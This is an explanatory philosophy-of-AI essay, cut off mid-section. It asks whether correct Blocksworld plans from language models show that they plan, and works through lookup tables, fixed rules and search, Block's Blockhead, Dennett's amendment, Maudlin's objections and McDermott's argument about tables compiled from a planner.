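# Lookup tables, Blockhead, and whether working plans show that a language model plans

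## What it means to plan, and how a plan can be written without planning

In artificial intelligence, a *plan* is a sequence of actions meant to lead from a given situation to a goal, such as the order of a delivery van's stops or the moves that turn one arrangement of objects into another. Computer scientists have studied programs that produce plans since the 1960s. Large language models, the neural networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, now produce working plans too, although nobody built a planning procedure into them. A thought experiment from 1981 by the philosopher Ned Block gives a reason to doubt the natural conclusion that these models plan. Block imagined a machine that converses sensibly by looking up stored conversations.

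Written out in full, the argument from working plans to planning has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The text that a language model writes contains plans that work in novel situations.
2. Such plans do not come about by luck, so something must have worked them out.
3. Therefore the system that wrote the text plans.

The first premise has strong support. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 360 new planning problems and checked every answer with a program. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of them, more than any of the three conventional planning programs tested for comparison. The researchers also go part of the way to the conclusion, arguing that strong performance signals "genuine reasoning ability rather than simply task memorization" because planning problems come in many kinds and range from trivial to extremely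 hard.

The second premise is hard to deny, since a random series of moves almost never reaches a goal that lies dozens of moves away. But its subject is an unnamed "something", while the conclusion is about the system that wrote the text. The conclusion follows only if that system did the working-out while it was answering, and did it by planning rather than by a process that takes less computation and gives the same result.

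### What a text predictor does

A *text predictor* is a network trained to give probabilities for the next *token* (a word or piece of a word) in a text. After "To be or not to", a good predictor gives "be" a high probability. A *forward pass* is one run of the network from input to output, and it yields one token. The surrounding program adds that token to the text and runs the network again, so a plan a few hundred words long takes several hundred passes.

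A language model could in principle plan in its *reasoning trace* or in its internal state during forward passes. The reasoning trace is the intermediate text that many current models write before their answer and can read back as working memory. Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that a trace lets a model solve step-by-step problems that no single forward pass could handle. They also report experiments in which the trace's logical validity had surprisingly little to do with whether the final answer was right, so a trace that reads like planning is weak evidence by itself. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) uses the term *latent planning* for planning that occurs entirely in the internal state, where readers of the text can't see it.

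"Text predictor" only partly describes today's assistants. Developers first train a network to predict an enormous body of text, then train it further on sample conversations and by *reinforcement*: the model produces answers, human ratings or automatic checks score them, and the training program adjusts the network to make high-scoring answers more likely. DeepSeek-R1, one of the models that Corrêa and colleagues tested, produces reasoning traces because of this kind of training. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference from "its first training task was predicting tokens" to "all it does is predict tokens". The inference fails because a network's training task does not fully describe what the network does. Rejecting it removes one quick argument against planning in language models but does not show that they plan.

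### One problem, three machines

Blocksworld (not named after Ned Block) is a puzzle in which stacks of blocks must be rearranged one block at a time. Slaney and Thiébaux write in *Blocks World* that it has been by far the most frequent example in the AI planning literature since the 1960s. Gupta and Nau (1992) give the usual rules in *On the complexity of blocks-world planning*. Every block sits on the table or on one other block. Only a *clear* block, one with nothing on top of it, can be moved, and it can go to the table or onto another clear block. Language models are usually given the puzzle in words. *PlanBench* (2022) is a common set of planning tests for language models, and each of its Blocksworld problems is a paragraph of English that lists the permitted actions, describes where the coloured blocks are and states the goal.

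Take three blocks:

```
start:   C            goal:   A
         A   B                B
                              C
```

The shortest plan moves C to the table, then B onto C, then A onto B. Planning researchers call this problem Sussman's anomaly, after the man who made it well known. It is tricky because B can go onto C at once, which meets part of the goal but buries A under two blocks.

Suppose three machines each receive this problem and each print the three-move plan.

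The first is a *lookup table*, which stores an output for each input and returns it when given that input. Three blocks can stand in 13 arrangements, so a table of plans for every pair of start and finish needs 169 entries, and the number rises steeply with more blocks. *GAZP vs. GLUT* (2008), an essay by the AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, illustrates the idea with multiplication. A program that multiplies whole numbers from 1 to 100 can give the same answers by calculating each product on demand or by fetching it from a list of 10,000 products prepared beforehand.

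The next machine follows a *fixed rule*, a short procedure that yields an action for every situation without comparing possible futures. The rule puts every misplaced block on the table, then builds the goal stacks from the bottom up. A block is misplaced if its position, or that of any block beneath it, is incompatible with the goal. Here all three blocks are misplaced, because C belongs on the table, B on C, and A on B. A and B are already on the table, so the rule moves C to the table, then B onto C and A onto B. The rule works for any solvable Blocksworld problem, with any number of blocks, and fits into a few sentences. *Chain of Thoughtlessness?* (2024) uses a version of it, written in plain English with worked examples, as a prompt for the language model GPT-4.

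The last machine uses *search*, which means it generates several possible courses of action and compares where they lead. Three moves are legal at the start (C to the table, C onto B, B onto C), and they lead to ten sequences of two moves and 31 of three. Of the 44 sequences of one to three moves, exactly one ends in the goal, and the machine prints it. The machine rejects every sequence that begins with the tempting move of B onto C, because none of them reaches the goal within three moves.

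You can't tell from the plan which machine wrote it. Other problems do distinguish the machines, but imperfectly. Suppose A is on B, C is beside them, and the goal is to have A on C. Search finds the one-move plan, while the fixed rule takes two moves because it first puts A on the table. The rule's plan is never more than twice as long as the shortest one, because any plan must move each misplaced block at least once and the rule moves no block more than twice. *Symmetry-Aware Transformer Training for Automated Planning* (2025) describes the simplest version of the rule, which clears every block to the table, as a "simple polynomial policy". A *policy* specifies which action to take in each situation, and "polynomial" means that the work grows only moderately with the size of the problem.

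However, following a rule doesn't always produce a wasted move. Gupta and Nau describe a refined rule that moves a block straight to its final place whenever possible, and that rule also solves the problem in one move. It can miss the shortest plan only when blocks are in a *deadlock*, standing in one another's way or in their own, so that some block must go to the table first. With several deadlocks at once, the choice of which block to move there affects the length of the plan. They prove that finding the shortest plan is NP-hard in general, so no known method is guaranteed to stay fast as the number of blocks grows.

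Suppose the problem stays the same but the table has room for only two blocks. B and C fill it. The fixed rule calls for moving A to the table, so the machine gets stuck. The search machine, once someone has corrected its list of legal moves, still finds the move of A onto C. Gupta and Nau point out that fast procedures also exist for small tables, provided the plan need not be the shortest. A programmer could give the stuck machine one of these procedures, but somebody has to find it first.

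### Two questions about a machine that prints plans

*Planning* here means producing a plan by representing possible actions and their results and choosing among them to reach the goal. The textbook *Acting, Planning, and Learning* (Nau, 2025) likewise describes planning as relying on prediction and search, with a model of what each action would do and a search over the predicted situations. The lookup table has neither. The fixed-rule machine is harder to classify. It does predict, because to print a whole plan in advance it has to keep track of where the blocks would be after each move, but it never has two courses of action to choose between.

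| Machine | Holds a separate answer for each problem? | Plans when it receives the problem? |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | Yes | No |
| Fixed rule | No | No |
| Search | No | Yes |

For any system that prints good plans, we should ask whether it is a table and, if it isn't, whether it plans. Showing that it isn't a table doesn't show that it plans, though the two are easy to confuse. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) suggest treating the idea that language models merely retrieve stored text as a null hypothesis, and they think the evidence refutes it. Even if they are right, a model could be producing its plans by either the rule or the search.

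Researchers trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, only on records of moves in the board game Othello. They and a later team could read the board position from the network's internal state, and when they changed a square in that internal board, the network's next move changed to fit. This is good evidence that the network has a *world model*, at least in the modest sense of an internal board that its choice of move depends on, but it isn't evidence that the network plays out alternative continuations. Millière and Buckner say it may only have learned a sophisticated policy.

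Some researchers who look for planning inside language models do not require the model to compare alternatives. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) counts a model as planning when some internal feature encodes a future token and also influences the tokens written before it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, define planning as reasoning about which actions a goal requires, and in what order. They warn that information about later tokens inside a model is not enough to show planning. An observer could probably decode many later numbers from inside a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, yet counting in twos takes no planning. A network could meet either definition without comparing alternatives. A report that a model "plans" may therefore be true under one of these definitions but unproven under the stricter one, which requires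 such a comparison.

### When the planning took place

*GAZP vs. GLUT* criticizes philosophers who assume giant lookup tables without explaining where the entries came from. It argues that a table full of correct answers is so improbable that it needs an explanation. Someone could have produced the 169 entries in this table by running the search machine on every problem and saving the results. In that case premise 2 is true, since something did work out each plan by planning. The conclusion is still false of the table, because the planning was over before anyone asked a question.

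A language model's plans could draw on planning done before the user asks a question. Its training text contains problems that people and conventional planning programs have already solved. Reinforcement learning may also count as earlier planning, since it runs through many attempts and strengthens whatever led to the successful ones, which is a kind of comparison of outcomes. *Amortized planning* means training a system on the results of earlier planning so that it answers without repeating the search. The model could instead plan when it is asked, either in its reasoning trace or in its hidden states. A system can also do both, like a chess player who knows the openings by heart and calculates from there.

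The work a model does after it receives a question need not be planning either. Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini's traces on Blocksworld problems and found that the model often unstacked all the blocks onto the table and then built the goal from scratch. This takes a lot of text and care, but the procedure is a fixed rule that has been in print since at least 1992.

### What "novel" can mean

Premise 1 depends on what "novel" means. A problem is novel if its answer is not in the training data, but it can differ from that data by a little or a lot.

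The smallest change to a problem is to reword it. Renaming the blocks red, blue and green, or replacing every name with a string of random letters, leaves the problem itself the same. A lookup table that matches questions letter by letter would fail on the new wording, but one that first translated each question into a standard form would still work. Corrêa and colleagues ran this kind of test, and in its traces Gemini repeatedly recognised Blocksworld despite the random names.

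A new instance is a bigger change. It keeps the same rules but has an arrangement or goal that nobody has posed before. The 360 problems were new in this way, with 45 from each of eight families, including Blocksworld problems of up to 477 blocks, compared with at most five in *PlanBench*. A system can't have stored the answer to a new instance, but it could still use the fixed rule, which works the same way for 477 blocks as for three.

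A problem can also be of a new kind, where the rules change, as with the table that holds two blocks. A rule for solving the old kind can then fail. All eight families came from a 2023 planning competition, so the models in that study faced new instances of old kinds of problem.

Statisticians make a related distinction between *interpolation*, answering cases close to the training examples, and *extrapolation*, answering cases far from them. Millière and Buckner add that "close" presupposes some appropriate measure of similarity. In Blocksworld, a problem with 477 blocks is far from anything in *PlanBench* if similarity is measured by the number of blocks, but it is close to the three-block problem if similarity is measured by the solution procedure, because the same procedure solves both and only the number of moves differs.

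## Block's machine of stored conversations

A table of plans for three blocks needs 169 entries. Block's machine is a lookup table for all conversation, with a stored answer to anything a person could type in an hour. Block was writing about intelligence in general, but people can type requests for plans, so the machine has to handle those too.

### The theory Block wanted to refute

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game, now known as the Turing test. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a computer and a person and tries to tell which is the computer. Many readers took the game to imply that a system is intelligent if it can sustain such a conversation. This theory is a form of behaviourism, the view that having a mind depends only on what one does or would do, regardless of what goes on inside.

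In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block strengthens the theory before arguing against it. The theory relies on a human judge, who can be fooled. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a 200-line program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out words such as "father" and returning a stock question, and his secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Whether a machine thinks shouldn't depend on how gullible people are, so Block drops the judge and supposes, for the sake of argument, that someone has defined a "sensible" reply without presupposing intelligence. He also replaces the disposition to reply sensibly with the capacity to do so, because a paralysed person, or a clever one who plays dumb, has the capacity without using it.

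He calls the result the *neo-Turing Test conception*. It equates intelligence, or at least conversational intelligence, with the capacity to give sensible replies to a series of remarks, "whatever they may be". Because of the last phrase, a system must have a sensible answer to everything its partner could have typed, not just what the partner did type.

Block defends *psychologism*, the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. If he is right, two systems could behave identically in every actual and possible situation while only one of them is intelligent. He doesn't require intelligent beings to be alike inside. If we met Martians who contributed to our journals and made films we enjoyed, and then learned that their minds work quite differently from ours, it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent for that reason. Psychologism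 requires only that at least one kind of processing never amounts to intelligence, however good the behaviour it produces, and Block's machine is meant to be an example.

### How the machine works

A string of sentences is *typable* if a person could type them one after another in an hour or less. English has a finite number of words, so the number of typable strings is finite, though enormous. A typable string is *sensible* if it reads as a conversation in which at least one party's contributions make sense. Even nonsense is a sensible reply if the first sentence asks for it.

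Block imagines a large, clever team of programmers who work for a very long time, on a very large grant, to write out all the sensible strings and record them on tape. To make the replies convincing, the programmers imitate a specific person. Block suggests his Aunt Bertha, whose nephew has brought her to a teletype to answer silly questions.

The interrogator starts the conversation by typing a sentence, A. The machine finds every recorded string that begins with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. The interrogator replies with C. The machine then finds the strings that begin with A, B and C in that order, picks one at random and types its fourth sentence. This continues until the hour is up.

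A variant stores a tree instead of the list of strings. The programmers write one reply to each possible opening, then one reply to each thing the interrogator could type next, and so on. Each conversation follows one path through the tree. The tree takes much less tape than the list because strings that begin the same way share one stored beginning.

Either version has the capacity that the neo-Turing Test conception equates with intelligence, yet Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". He attributes any intelligence it displays to its programmers. If it makes a clever pun, one of them thought of that pun. But he thinks a machine built with general principles of learning and problem solving would have its own intelligence, just as children's intelligence is theirs and not their parents'.

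The same method could in principle produce a robot that acts sensibly everywhere, as well as a machine that converses by typing. An intelligent being could have eyes that deliver a series of black-and-white dot pictures. Only finitely many such series fit into a given time, so programmers could in principle list them all and record a sensible movement for each.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, and the computer scientist John McCarthy had sketched the idea in 1956. They imagined a machine with an arbitrarily chosen response to every possible input. It takes the whole past conversation as its input and "merely looks up in a 'dictionary' the appropriate response". They raised this possibility in a few sentences, as a disadvantage of what they took to be Turing's definition of thinking. Block worked out how to construct such a machine and defended the construction at length,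 and the machine was later named "Blockhead" after him.

### Asking it for a plan

In the three-block problem from the previous section, C stands on A, B stands beside them, and the goal is A on B on C. If the interrogator types all this as one sentence, the machine finds the strings that begin with exactly that sentence, picks one and types what comes next: move C to the table, then B onto C, then A onto B.

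The plan is correct. The machine produced it by comparing typed text with recorded text and choosing at random among the matches, all of which someone had already approved. Block calls the machine a string-searcher, and it searches only for matching recordings. Nothing in it represents how the blocks would be arranged after a move.

Any planning took place when the programmers decided which strings were sensible. One of them may have worked out which moves reach the goal, perhaps by trying B onto C first and seeing that this buries A. If the programmer used the fixed rule instead, nobody compared alternatives at any stage, and the plan still works.

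Suppose the interrogator adds that the table has room for only two blocks. A and B fill it, so C can't go to the table. From the starting position a player can reach only three other arrangements (A beside C-on-B, and two stacks of all three blocks), and none of them is the goal. The sensible reply is that the task is now impossible, and the machine types that reply at once. It does so by finding a string that begins with the problem, the first plan and the new condition, and typing the fourth sentence. A programmer had foreseen this condition, along with every other condition that anyone could type in the time, but to the interrogator the reply looks like the work of someone thinking again after meeting an unexpected obstacle.

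Rewording the problem, rearranging the blocks or changing the rules wouldn't expose Block's machine in a conversation of an hour or less. Its tape already holds an answer to anything that someone could type in that time.

### Borrowed moves and an accidental tape

A critic might object that Block is giving the word "intelligent" a new meaning, since people normally judge intelligence by performance. Block replies with a chess example. Jones plays two grandmasters at once, with black against the first and white against the second. He copies the first grandmaster's opening move onto the second board, plays the second grandmaster's reply on the first board, and relays every later move the same way. The grandmasters are in effect playing each other, so Jones is certain to score one point out of two, a good result for someone who may hardly know the rules. Anyone who learns of this method stops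 thinking he is a genius. Block concludes that our ordinary concept of intelligence already allows for misleading performances, and that a performance misleads to the degree that it echoes somebody else's intelligence.

Jones differs from the machine in a way that matters for planning, because the grandmasters whose moves he relays think about the current position during the game. The machine's programmers finished their work before the conversation began and never receive the interrogator's messages. Block makes the same contrast with a two-way radio, which produces sensible replies only because the person at the other end hears the questions. A language model that passed a Blocksworld problem to a conventional planning program and copied out the answer would be in Jones's position.

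In footnote 16, Block writes that the machine would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced it, complete with its tape, and no programmers had ever existed. His reason is that its information processing would still be "of the most elementary sort". The machine's lack of intelligence therefore doesn't depend on its replies coming from other people, although the examples above suggest that it does.

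The accidental machine in the footnote would also print the three-move plan, even though nobody had ever worked it out. So the second premise of the argument from working plans to planning, that something must have worked the plans out, is overwhelmingly probable but not logically necessary. The footnote also shows that the machine fails to plan because it does so little between receiving the question and typing the answer. Learning from earlier planners doesn't disqualify it, since a chess teacher's pupil does the same and can still plan.

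### A tape too long to exist

Block takes his figures from an estimate by the psychologist George Miller that English has about 10^30 grammatical sentences of 20 words. He supposes, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10^15 of them are meaningful, and that an hour's conversation contains about 100 sentences. The number of possible strings is then (10^15)^100, or 10^1500, which exceeds the number of particles in the universe. In the tree version, the programmers need only one reply to each possible sequence of the interrogator's sentences. If the two parties alternate, the interrogator contributes 50 of the 100 sentences, which still makes about 10^750 paths. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) gives a figure of 10^400 entries for conversations of only 100 words with a vocabulary of 10,000.

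Block answers that the machine only has to be logically possible. He is arguing against a claim about what intelligence *is*, and one conceivable exception, however far-fetched, refutes such a claim. He compares the claim to a definition of life that implies paper clips are alive, which you could reject without having a better definition.

Block also argues, less convincingly, that something like the machine might be physically possible. He suggests that the tape might fit inside a head in a region of the universe where matter is infinitely divisible. More practically, the programmers could restrict the conversation to Basic English, which has 850 words, or combine a small set of trees with tricks like those of Weizenbaum's psychiatrist program. Block concedes that such measures only postpone the combinatorial explosion. A machine that relies on tricks is also no longer a pure lookup table,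 which is why McDermott (2013) insists on an exhaustive table in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*.

Another objection is that the programmers have to know how long the conversation will last, while a person seems able to carry on indefinitely. Block points out that people die, so no human could pass a test lasting 500 years. The critic can reply that people *would* carry on if they had unlimited memory and never tired. But that reply relies on facts about people's internal mechanisms, which a behaviourist has promised not to use.

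This exchange bears on the idea that a finite system facing open-ended inputs has to plan. A person or a computer meets a finite number of inputs in its lifetime, so a finite table could in principle cover them all. "Open-ended" can only mean that there are too many inputs to store, which depends on how much the system can hold and how varied its inputs are.

### An amended definition

At a conference in 1978, the philosopher Daniel Dennett responded to an early version of the paper by suggesting that the size problem be built into the definition of intelligence, which would become the capacity to respond sensibly in a way that averts an exponential explosion of search. In such an explosion, each added step multiplies the work. If one more step takes ten times the resources, two more take a hundred times. Dennett was drawing on the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who had described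 averting this explosion as the task of intelligence.

Block first observes that the amendment gives him what he wanted. It places a condition on the internal process, so anyone who accepts it has accepted psychologism. He then presents a dilemma about the word "avert":

- If it means *postponing* the explosion for long enough, his machine or some variant may qualify, since it only has to last for one conversation of reasonable length.
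- If it means *avoiding* the explosion altogether, human beings may not qualify, because our own methods may also work only on problems of moderate size.

The first half of the dilemma is weak outside philosophy because it depends on the physical speculations about divisible matter and bags of tricks. The actual universe could not hold 10^750 stored replies, so storing them is not a way to postpone the combinatorial explosion. The second half is stronger, and Blocksworld supports it. Finding the shortest plan there is NP-hard, so a definition that demanded complete avoidance of the explosion would exclude the search machine of the previous section, the only machine there that clearly planned.

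A graded measure removes the need to choose between postponing the problem and avoiding it. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* divides the logarithm of the number of distinguishable outputs by the amount of information stored. A table with *m* entries of *b* bits each scores log₂(*m*)/(*mb*). For 10,000 entries of 14 bits, that is about 0.0001. The score falls as the table grows, so Blockhead scores close to zero however well it talks. Like Dennett's amendment, this measure requires looking inside the system. It is also limited as a test of planning, because the fixed rule for Blocksworld is short and general and would presumably score well without doing any planning.

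Block doubts that any such condition will rule out every unintelligent machine. He imagines a computer that calculates the path of every particle in your body to predict what your fingers will type. It avoids the exponential explosion because it solves the same equations over and over. He thinks it is arguably unintelligent, though he says he lacks the space to complete the argument. A similar device would store a description of your psychological mechanisms and deduce from it what you would say.

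This psychological simulator is a much harder case than the table. Suppose you solve the three-block problem by considering moving B onto C, noticing that this leaves A buried, and rejecting the move. A computer that deduces your answer by following the same steps represents both the move and its result after it receives the question. That nearly meets the definition of planning used here, whether or not the computer is intelligent or has thoughts. A network trained to predict what people write might resemble this simulator more than it resembles the tape.

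### Ben-Yami's objection

Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees that the machine lacks intelligence, but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its internal processes. He argues that the example therefore supports a version of behaviourism. He cites Wittgenstein's view that, as far as psychology is concerned, there may be chaos inside.

If he is right, there must be something wrong with what the machine says or would say. Block designed the example so that no such fault would appear within the hour, since the programmers would have left any string with an odd reply off the tape. A critic could look for a fault after the hour, when the tape runs out, but human conversations also end.

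A more promising objection is that the typewritten machine's words aren't connected to its surroundings. A person at a teletype can report that it has started to rain or that someone has just knocked over the blocks, but Aunt Bertha's stored replies could match such events only by coincidence. This is a serious fault of behaviour if using words properly includes using them in dealings with things. The robot version doesn't have this fault. It has recorded responses to sensory input as well as to sentences, so it would report the rain when it rained. Ben-Yami would need to find a further fault that the robot shares.

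The objection is even weaker when applied to planning. If a search machine accepts only the same 169 problems as the table of 169 plans, and both print the same plan whenever several are equally short, nobody could tell them apart by their output. The search machine may take longer on some problems, but the table could store a matching delay with each plan. The machines still work differently, because the search machine compares courses of action while the table only looks up an entry. If planning is a particular way of producing plans, then whether a machine plans depends, by definition, on the process it uses.

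Someone could reject that definition and count anything as planning if it reliably produces workable plans and revises them when circumstances change. Block's machine would then be planning, and so would the accidental one. The word "planning" would no longer help explain how a language model arrives at its answers.

### Entailment and evidence

One claim *entails* another if there is no possible case in which the first is true and the second false. Block's machine is a possible case of good plans without planning, so his argument proves that competent output does not entail planning, however long the tape is. The argument does not show whether competent output is good *evidence* of planning.

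The philosopher Jack Copeland makes a similar distinction in his introduction to a 2004 reprint of Turing's paper. He considers the principle that anything that plays the imitation game satisfactorily thinks. He argues that the lookup table shows only that this principle is false in a possible world where computers can store astronomically large tables and search them in a reasonable time. Turing needed the principle to hold in the actual world, and Copeland finds no sign that Turing meant it as a definition. In a 1952 discussion, the mathematician Max Newman said that a routine for analysing chess completely would be easy to write but would take thousands of millions of years to run. Turing agreed that "all the real technical difficulty" would lie in the time factor.

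The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* distinguishes three things that passing the test might do. It might logically guarantee intelligence, give a sufficient but defeasible reason to attribute intelligence (one that further information could overturn), or give the hypothesis of intelligence some probabilistic support. Block's machine is a counterexample only to the first. Shieber (2008), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, tries to reconcile the conventional view that passing the test is not sufficient for intelligence with the feeling that only "orneriness" would make us deny intelligence to a machine that really passed.

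How strongly a working plan supports the hypothesis of planning depends on the rival explanations. A rival weakens the evidence if it would also lead us to expect the plan and has a reasonable chance of being true. Block's machine would print the plan every time, but its tape can't exist. The fixed rule for Blocksworld solves every solvable problem of the ordinary kind, and it is short enough for a network to have learned it. The rule therefore weakens the inference from plans to planning more than Block's machine does.

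Partial memory is also a serious rival explanation. A system can have stored the particular answer someone is about to ask for without storing every conversation.

### Language models as Blockheads

GPT-4 was probably trained on a large part of the internet, including an unknown share of the questions that researchers later used as tests. In their 2024 paper, Millière and Buckner compare such a model to a student who has found the answer key online, so that a teacher would learn little from a good mark. They also cite experiments in which neural networks learned the right answers to very large sets of randomly labelled examples, which had no underlying principle and could only be memorized. Retrieval is therefore a serious possibility for any single impressive answer, unless the researchers have ruled out *data contamination*, the presence of the test question in the training data.

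Millière and Buckner take as their null hypothesis that a language model is merely a Blockhead. They borrow this method from the study of animal minds, where psychologists follow Morgan's Canon, a rule against crediting an animal with a higher faculty when a simpler process explains what it does. The simpler process is usually a reflex or conditioning in animals, and would be memory lookup in AI.

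By 2026 Millière and Buckner state flatly that language models are not literally Blockheads. The models memorize some passages word for word, but they also produce text absent from their training data, and their capacity to memorize has a measurable limit. The two philosophers still regard good performance as "at best defeasible evidence" of the underlying ability, since a model can be right for the wrong reasons. They recommend controlled tests with new material and experiments on the network's internal mechanisms.

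Blockhead is too easy to rule out as the default explanation of working plans. A single correct plan for a problem whose solution was demonstrably not in the training data shows that the model did more than look up the answer. A more useful null hypothesis would be that the model follows a fixed rule, or a collection of such rules plus some memorized answers.

In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) asks whether the models' behaviour comes entirely from memorization and table lookup, or at least partly from *representations*, internal states that stand in for features of the world or of the input and guide what the system does. A table can imitate any finite system of representations, so the two are indistinguishable on the inputs the table covers, but they differ on others. For example, a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 has no entry for 13 × 12, but a system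 that represents numbers and can multiply them can still work out the answer.

Yetman relies on two experiments. In the first, the researchers who built Othello-GPT retrained it on game records that left out a quarter of the game tree, the branching set of all possible games. On unrestricted games, 99.98% of the retrained model's moves were legal, compared with 99.99% for the version trained on everything. In the second, another team gave a language model 60 pairs of colour codes and colour names from one part of the spectrum and asked it to name colours from a different part. The right name was among its top three answers 34% of the time, compared with 13% when the researchers scrambled the pairs at random. When they instead shifted all the codes systematically, keeping the relations between colours the same, the figure was 36%.

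Neither experiment tests planning, but the Othello result is the more impressive. The model's colour scores are modest, but it did no worse after the shift, when a memorized list of colour codes would have been useless.

A defender of the lookup table can allow it to make inexact matches. Some critics describe language models as performing *approximate retrieval*, in which a new input retrieves the answer stored for similar inputs. Yetman gives the example of a translation table that groups words by pairs of letters. The table has no entry for "kitty", but it matches the word to "kitten", the most similar entry, and correctly returns *chaton*. Yetman replies that such a table already contains representations of features of its inputs, so it is a version of his own view, not an alternative to it.

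An approximate match is more likely to fail for a plan than for a translation of "kitty". If the goal in the three-block problem changes from "A on B and B on C" to "A on C and C on B", only three letters differ, so a table that matches by wording would probably return the old plan, which builds the wrong stack. The right plan begins by moving C onto B. To retrieve a plan that works, the table would have to group problems by what their solutions require, and doing that is a large part of solving them.

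### The exchange of February 2026

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answer yes. They start from an informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. In a passage quoted in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* on Daily Nous, a news site for philosophers, they write that we infer other people's understanding from "behaviour, conversation and problem-solving", without looking inside their heads. They argue that no single test is decisive, that evidence accumulates, and that the same standard should apply to machines.

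The philosopher Tim Maudlin replied in the comments that a large enough lookup table could handle any task done through a keyboard, "but no one would say such a system is in the least intelligent". This objection succeeds against the definition, for Block's reasons. It doesn't undermine the claim that evidence accumulates, because evidence can be very strong even if an exception is possible.

Maudlin has another argument that does address the evidence. When we explain behaviour, we should use everything we know about where it came from. A glance is enough to tell you that an apple in a grocery grew on a tree. If you learned that many people had been making imitation fruit, and that some of it might be on the shelf, a glance would no longer be enough. We know that other people have human brains and went to school, and that engineers built the language models. So the same answer can be good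 evidence of intelligence when it comes from a person and poor evidence when it comes from a language model.

Another reader asked Maudlin whether performance alone could ever persuade him. He said no, and added that the size of the table doesn't matter because the example makes a conceptual point. He also said language models prove that an unintelligent system can produce generally good output without being bigger than the visible universe. This last claim assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the question in dispute.

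The comparison with fruit is his better argument, and it also applies to plans. A language model has been trained on far more worked solutions than any person has read, so a correct plan for a familiar kind of problem is weaker evidence of planning in the model than in a child who has never seen the puzzle. But the same rule about using everything we know also counts against the idea that the model is a lookup table, because we know roughly how much a model can store, and it is far too little to hold Block's tape.

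Researchers can also examine the network itself, while Turing's interrogator and the shopper in the grocery can't look inside what they are judging. Maudlin's comment also appeared under *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, a post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, where a co-author of Millière's joined the discussion. He doubted that it is still useful to ask whether models merely interpolate between training examples, because texts can differ along so many dimensions that almost any new input counts as extrapolation. He would rather ask which algorithm a network runs, and test the answer by changing the network's internal states.

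## A table made by running a planner in advance

Programmers wrote the entries on Block's tape one by one, but a program could write them instead. For example, someone could fill the table of 169 Blocksworld plans by running the search machine on every problem. McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, argues that a table made in roughly this way keeps whatever mental states the original program had. If he is right, a table made from a planner might still plan, and Block's machine would no longer be a clear example of a machine that produces good plans without planning.

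### Three ground rules

McDermott sets three conditions for any argument that relies on such a table:

1. The table must be exhaustive, with an entry for every possible conversation and no shortcuts.
2. It must not come from people who acted out all the conversations.
3. We must leave open the possibility that a computer program could model a human mind, at least apart from conscious experience.

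The ban on shortcuts covers devices such as *registers*, memory locations whose contents can change. A judge might type "My name is Pradeep" and later ask the machine to recall the name. An exhaustive table needs separate branches for Pradeep, Michio and every other name, while a table with a register to hold the name would need only one branch. McDermott forbids registers because a table with enough such devices becomes an ordinary program, which may not be trivial.

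He also emphasizes the table's size. He limits the judge to 500 characters per turn, mostly common words, and estimates that this leaves about 10^367 possible inputs. The observable universe has a volume of about 2 × 10^185 cubic Planck lengths, a unit far smaller than any atom, so even the entries for a single turn wouldn't fit in the universe at one per cubic Planck length.

McDermott thinks there would be nothing to discuss if modelling a mind were impossible, since Turing proposed his test for computers. Someone who is sure that no program could model a mind can ignore McDermott's conclusion, but that person doesn't need Block's machine either.

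### Actors who stay ahead of the judge

The rule against acting out the conversations excludes Block's way of making the table. McDermott defends the rule with a series of cases. In the simplest, an actor takes the test live and types what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. The judge is then talking to the actor, and anyone who entered the actor as a computer program would be cheating.

Now hire 10^367 actors, one for each thing the judge could type next. Before the judge types anything, each actor decides how Aunt Bertha would answer one possible input and records the answer. The judge types, a machine plays back the matching recording, and the actors start preparing for the next turn. McDermott says the judge is still talking to actors, with a delay. A troupe of 10^734 can stay two turns ahead, and a troupe of 10^1101 can stay three turns ahead. With about 10^17,500 actors, every answer to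 every possible conversation is on record before the hour begins. (That is McDermott's figure. Fifty turns of 10^367 inputs multiply out to 10^18,350, but the difference doesn't affect the argument.)

The last case in the series is Block's machine. McDermott finds no point at which the judge stops talking to the actors, and he denies that a longer delay would make a difference.

Block had already distinguished his machine from a two-way radio because the judge's questions never reach its programmers. This also separates the complete table from the other cases. A troupe that works 49 turns ahead in a 50-turn conversation still hears the judge's first remark before it prepares the final replies, whereas the makers of the complete table hear nothing. But this difference is too small to support much, because even the troupe that works one turn ahead records each answer before hearing the question.

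Block and McDermott can agree that one of the actors did the planning and the playback machine did none. If the judge types the three-block problem, the machine plays back the three moves worked out beforehand by the actor whose job was to answer exactly that text.

McDermott rejects the more general idea that every program merely passes on its programmer's thoughts. A game-playing program can find a forced win that its programmer could never have seen, so the programmer can't have made that discovery. By the same reasoning, if someone fills a table by running a search program, the plans in it are the search program's work.

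### Unrolling a small planner

McDermott has excluded actors, so he needs another way to make the table. He borrows one from compilers, the programs that translate human-written code into instructions for a processor. Compilers sometimes *unroll* a loop. For example, they might write a step out three times instead of giving an instruction to repeat it three times. This makes the program longer but can make it run faster.

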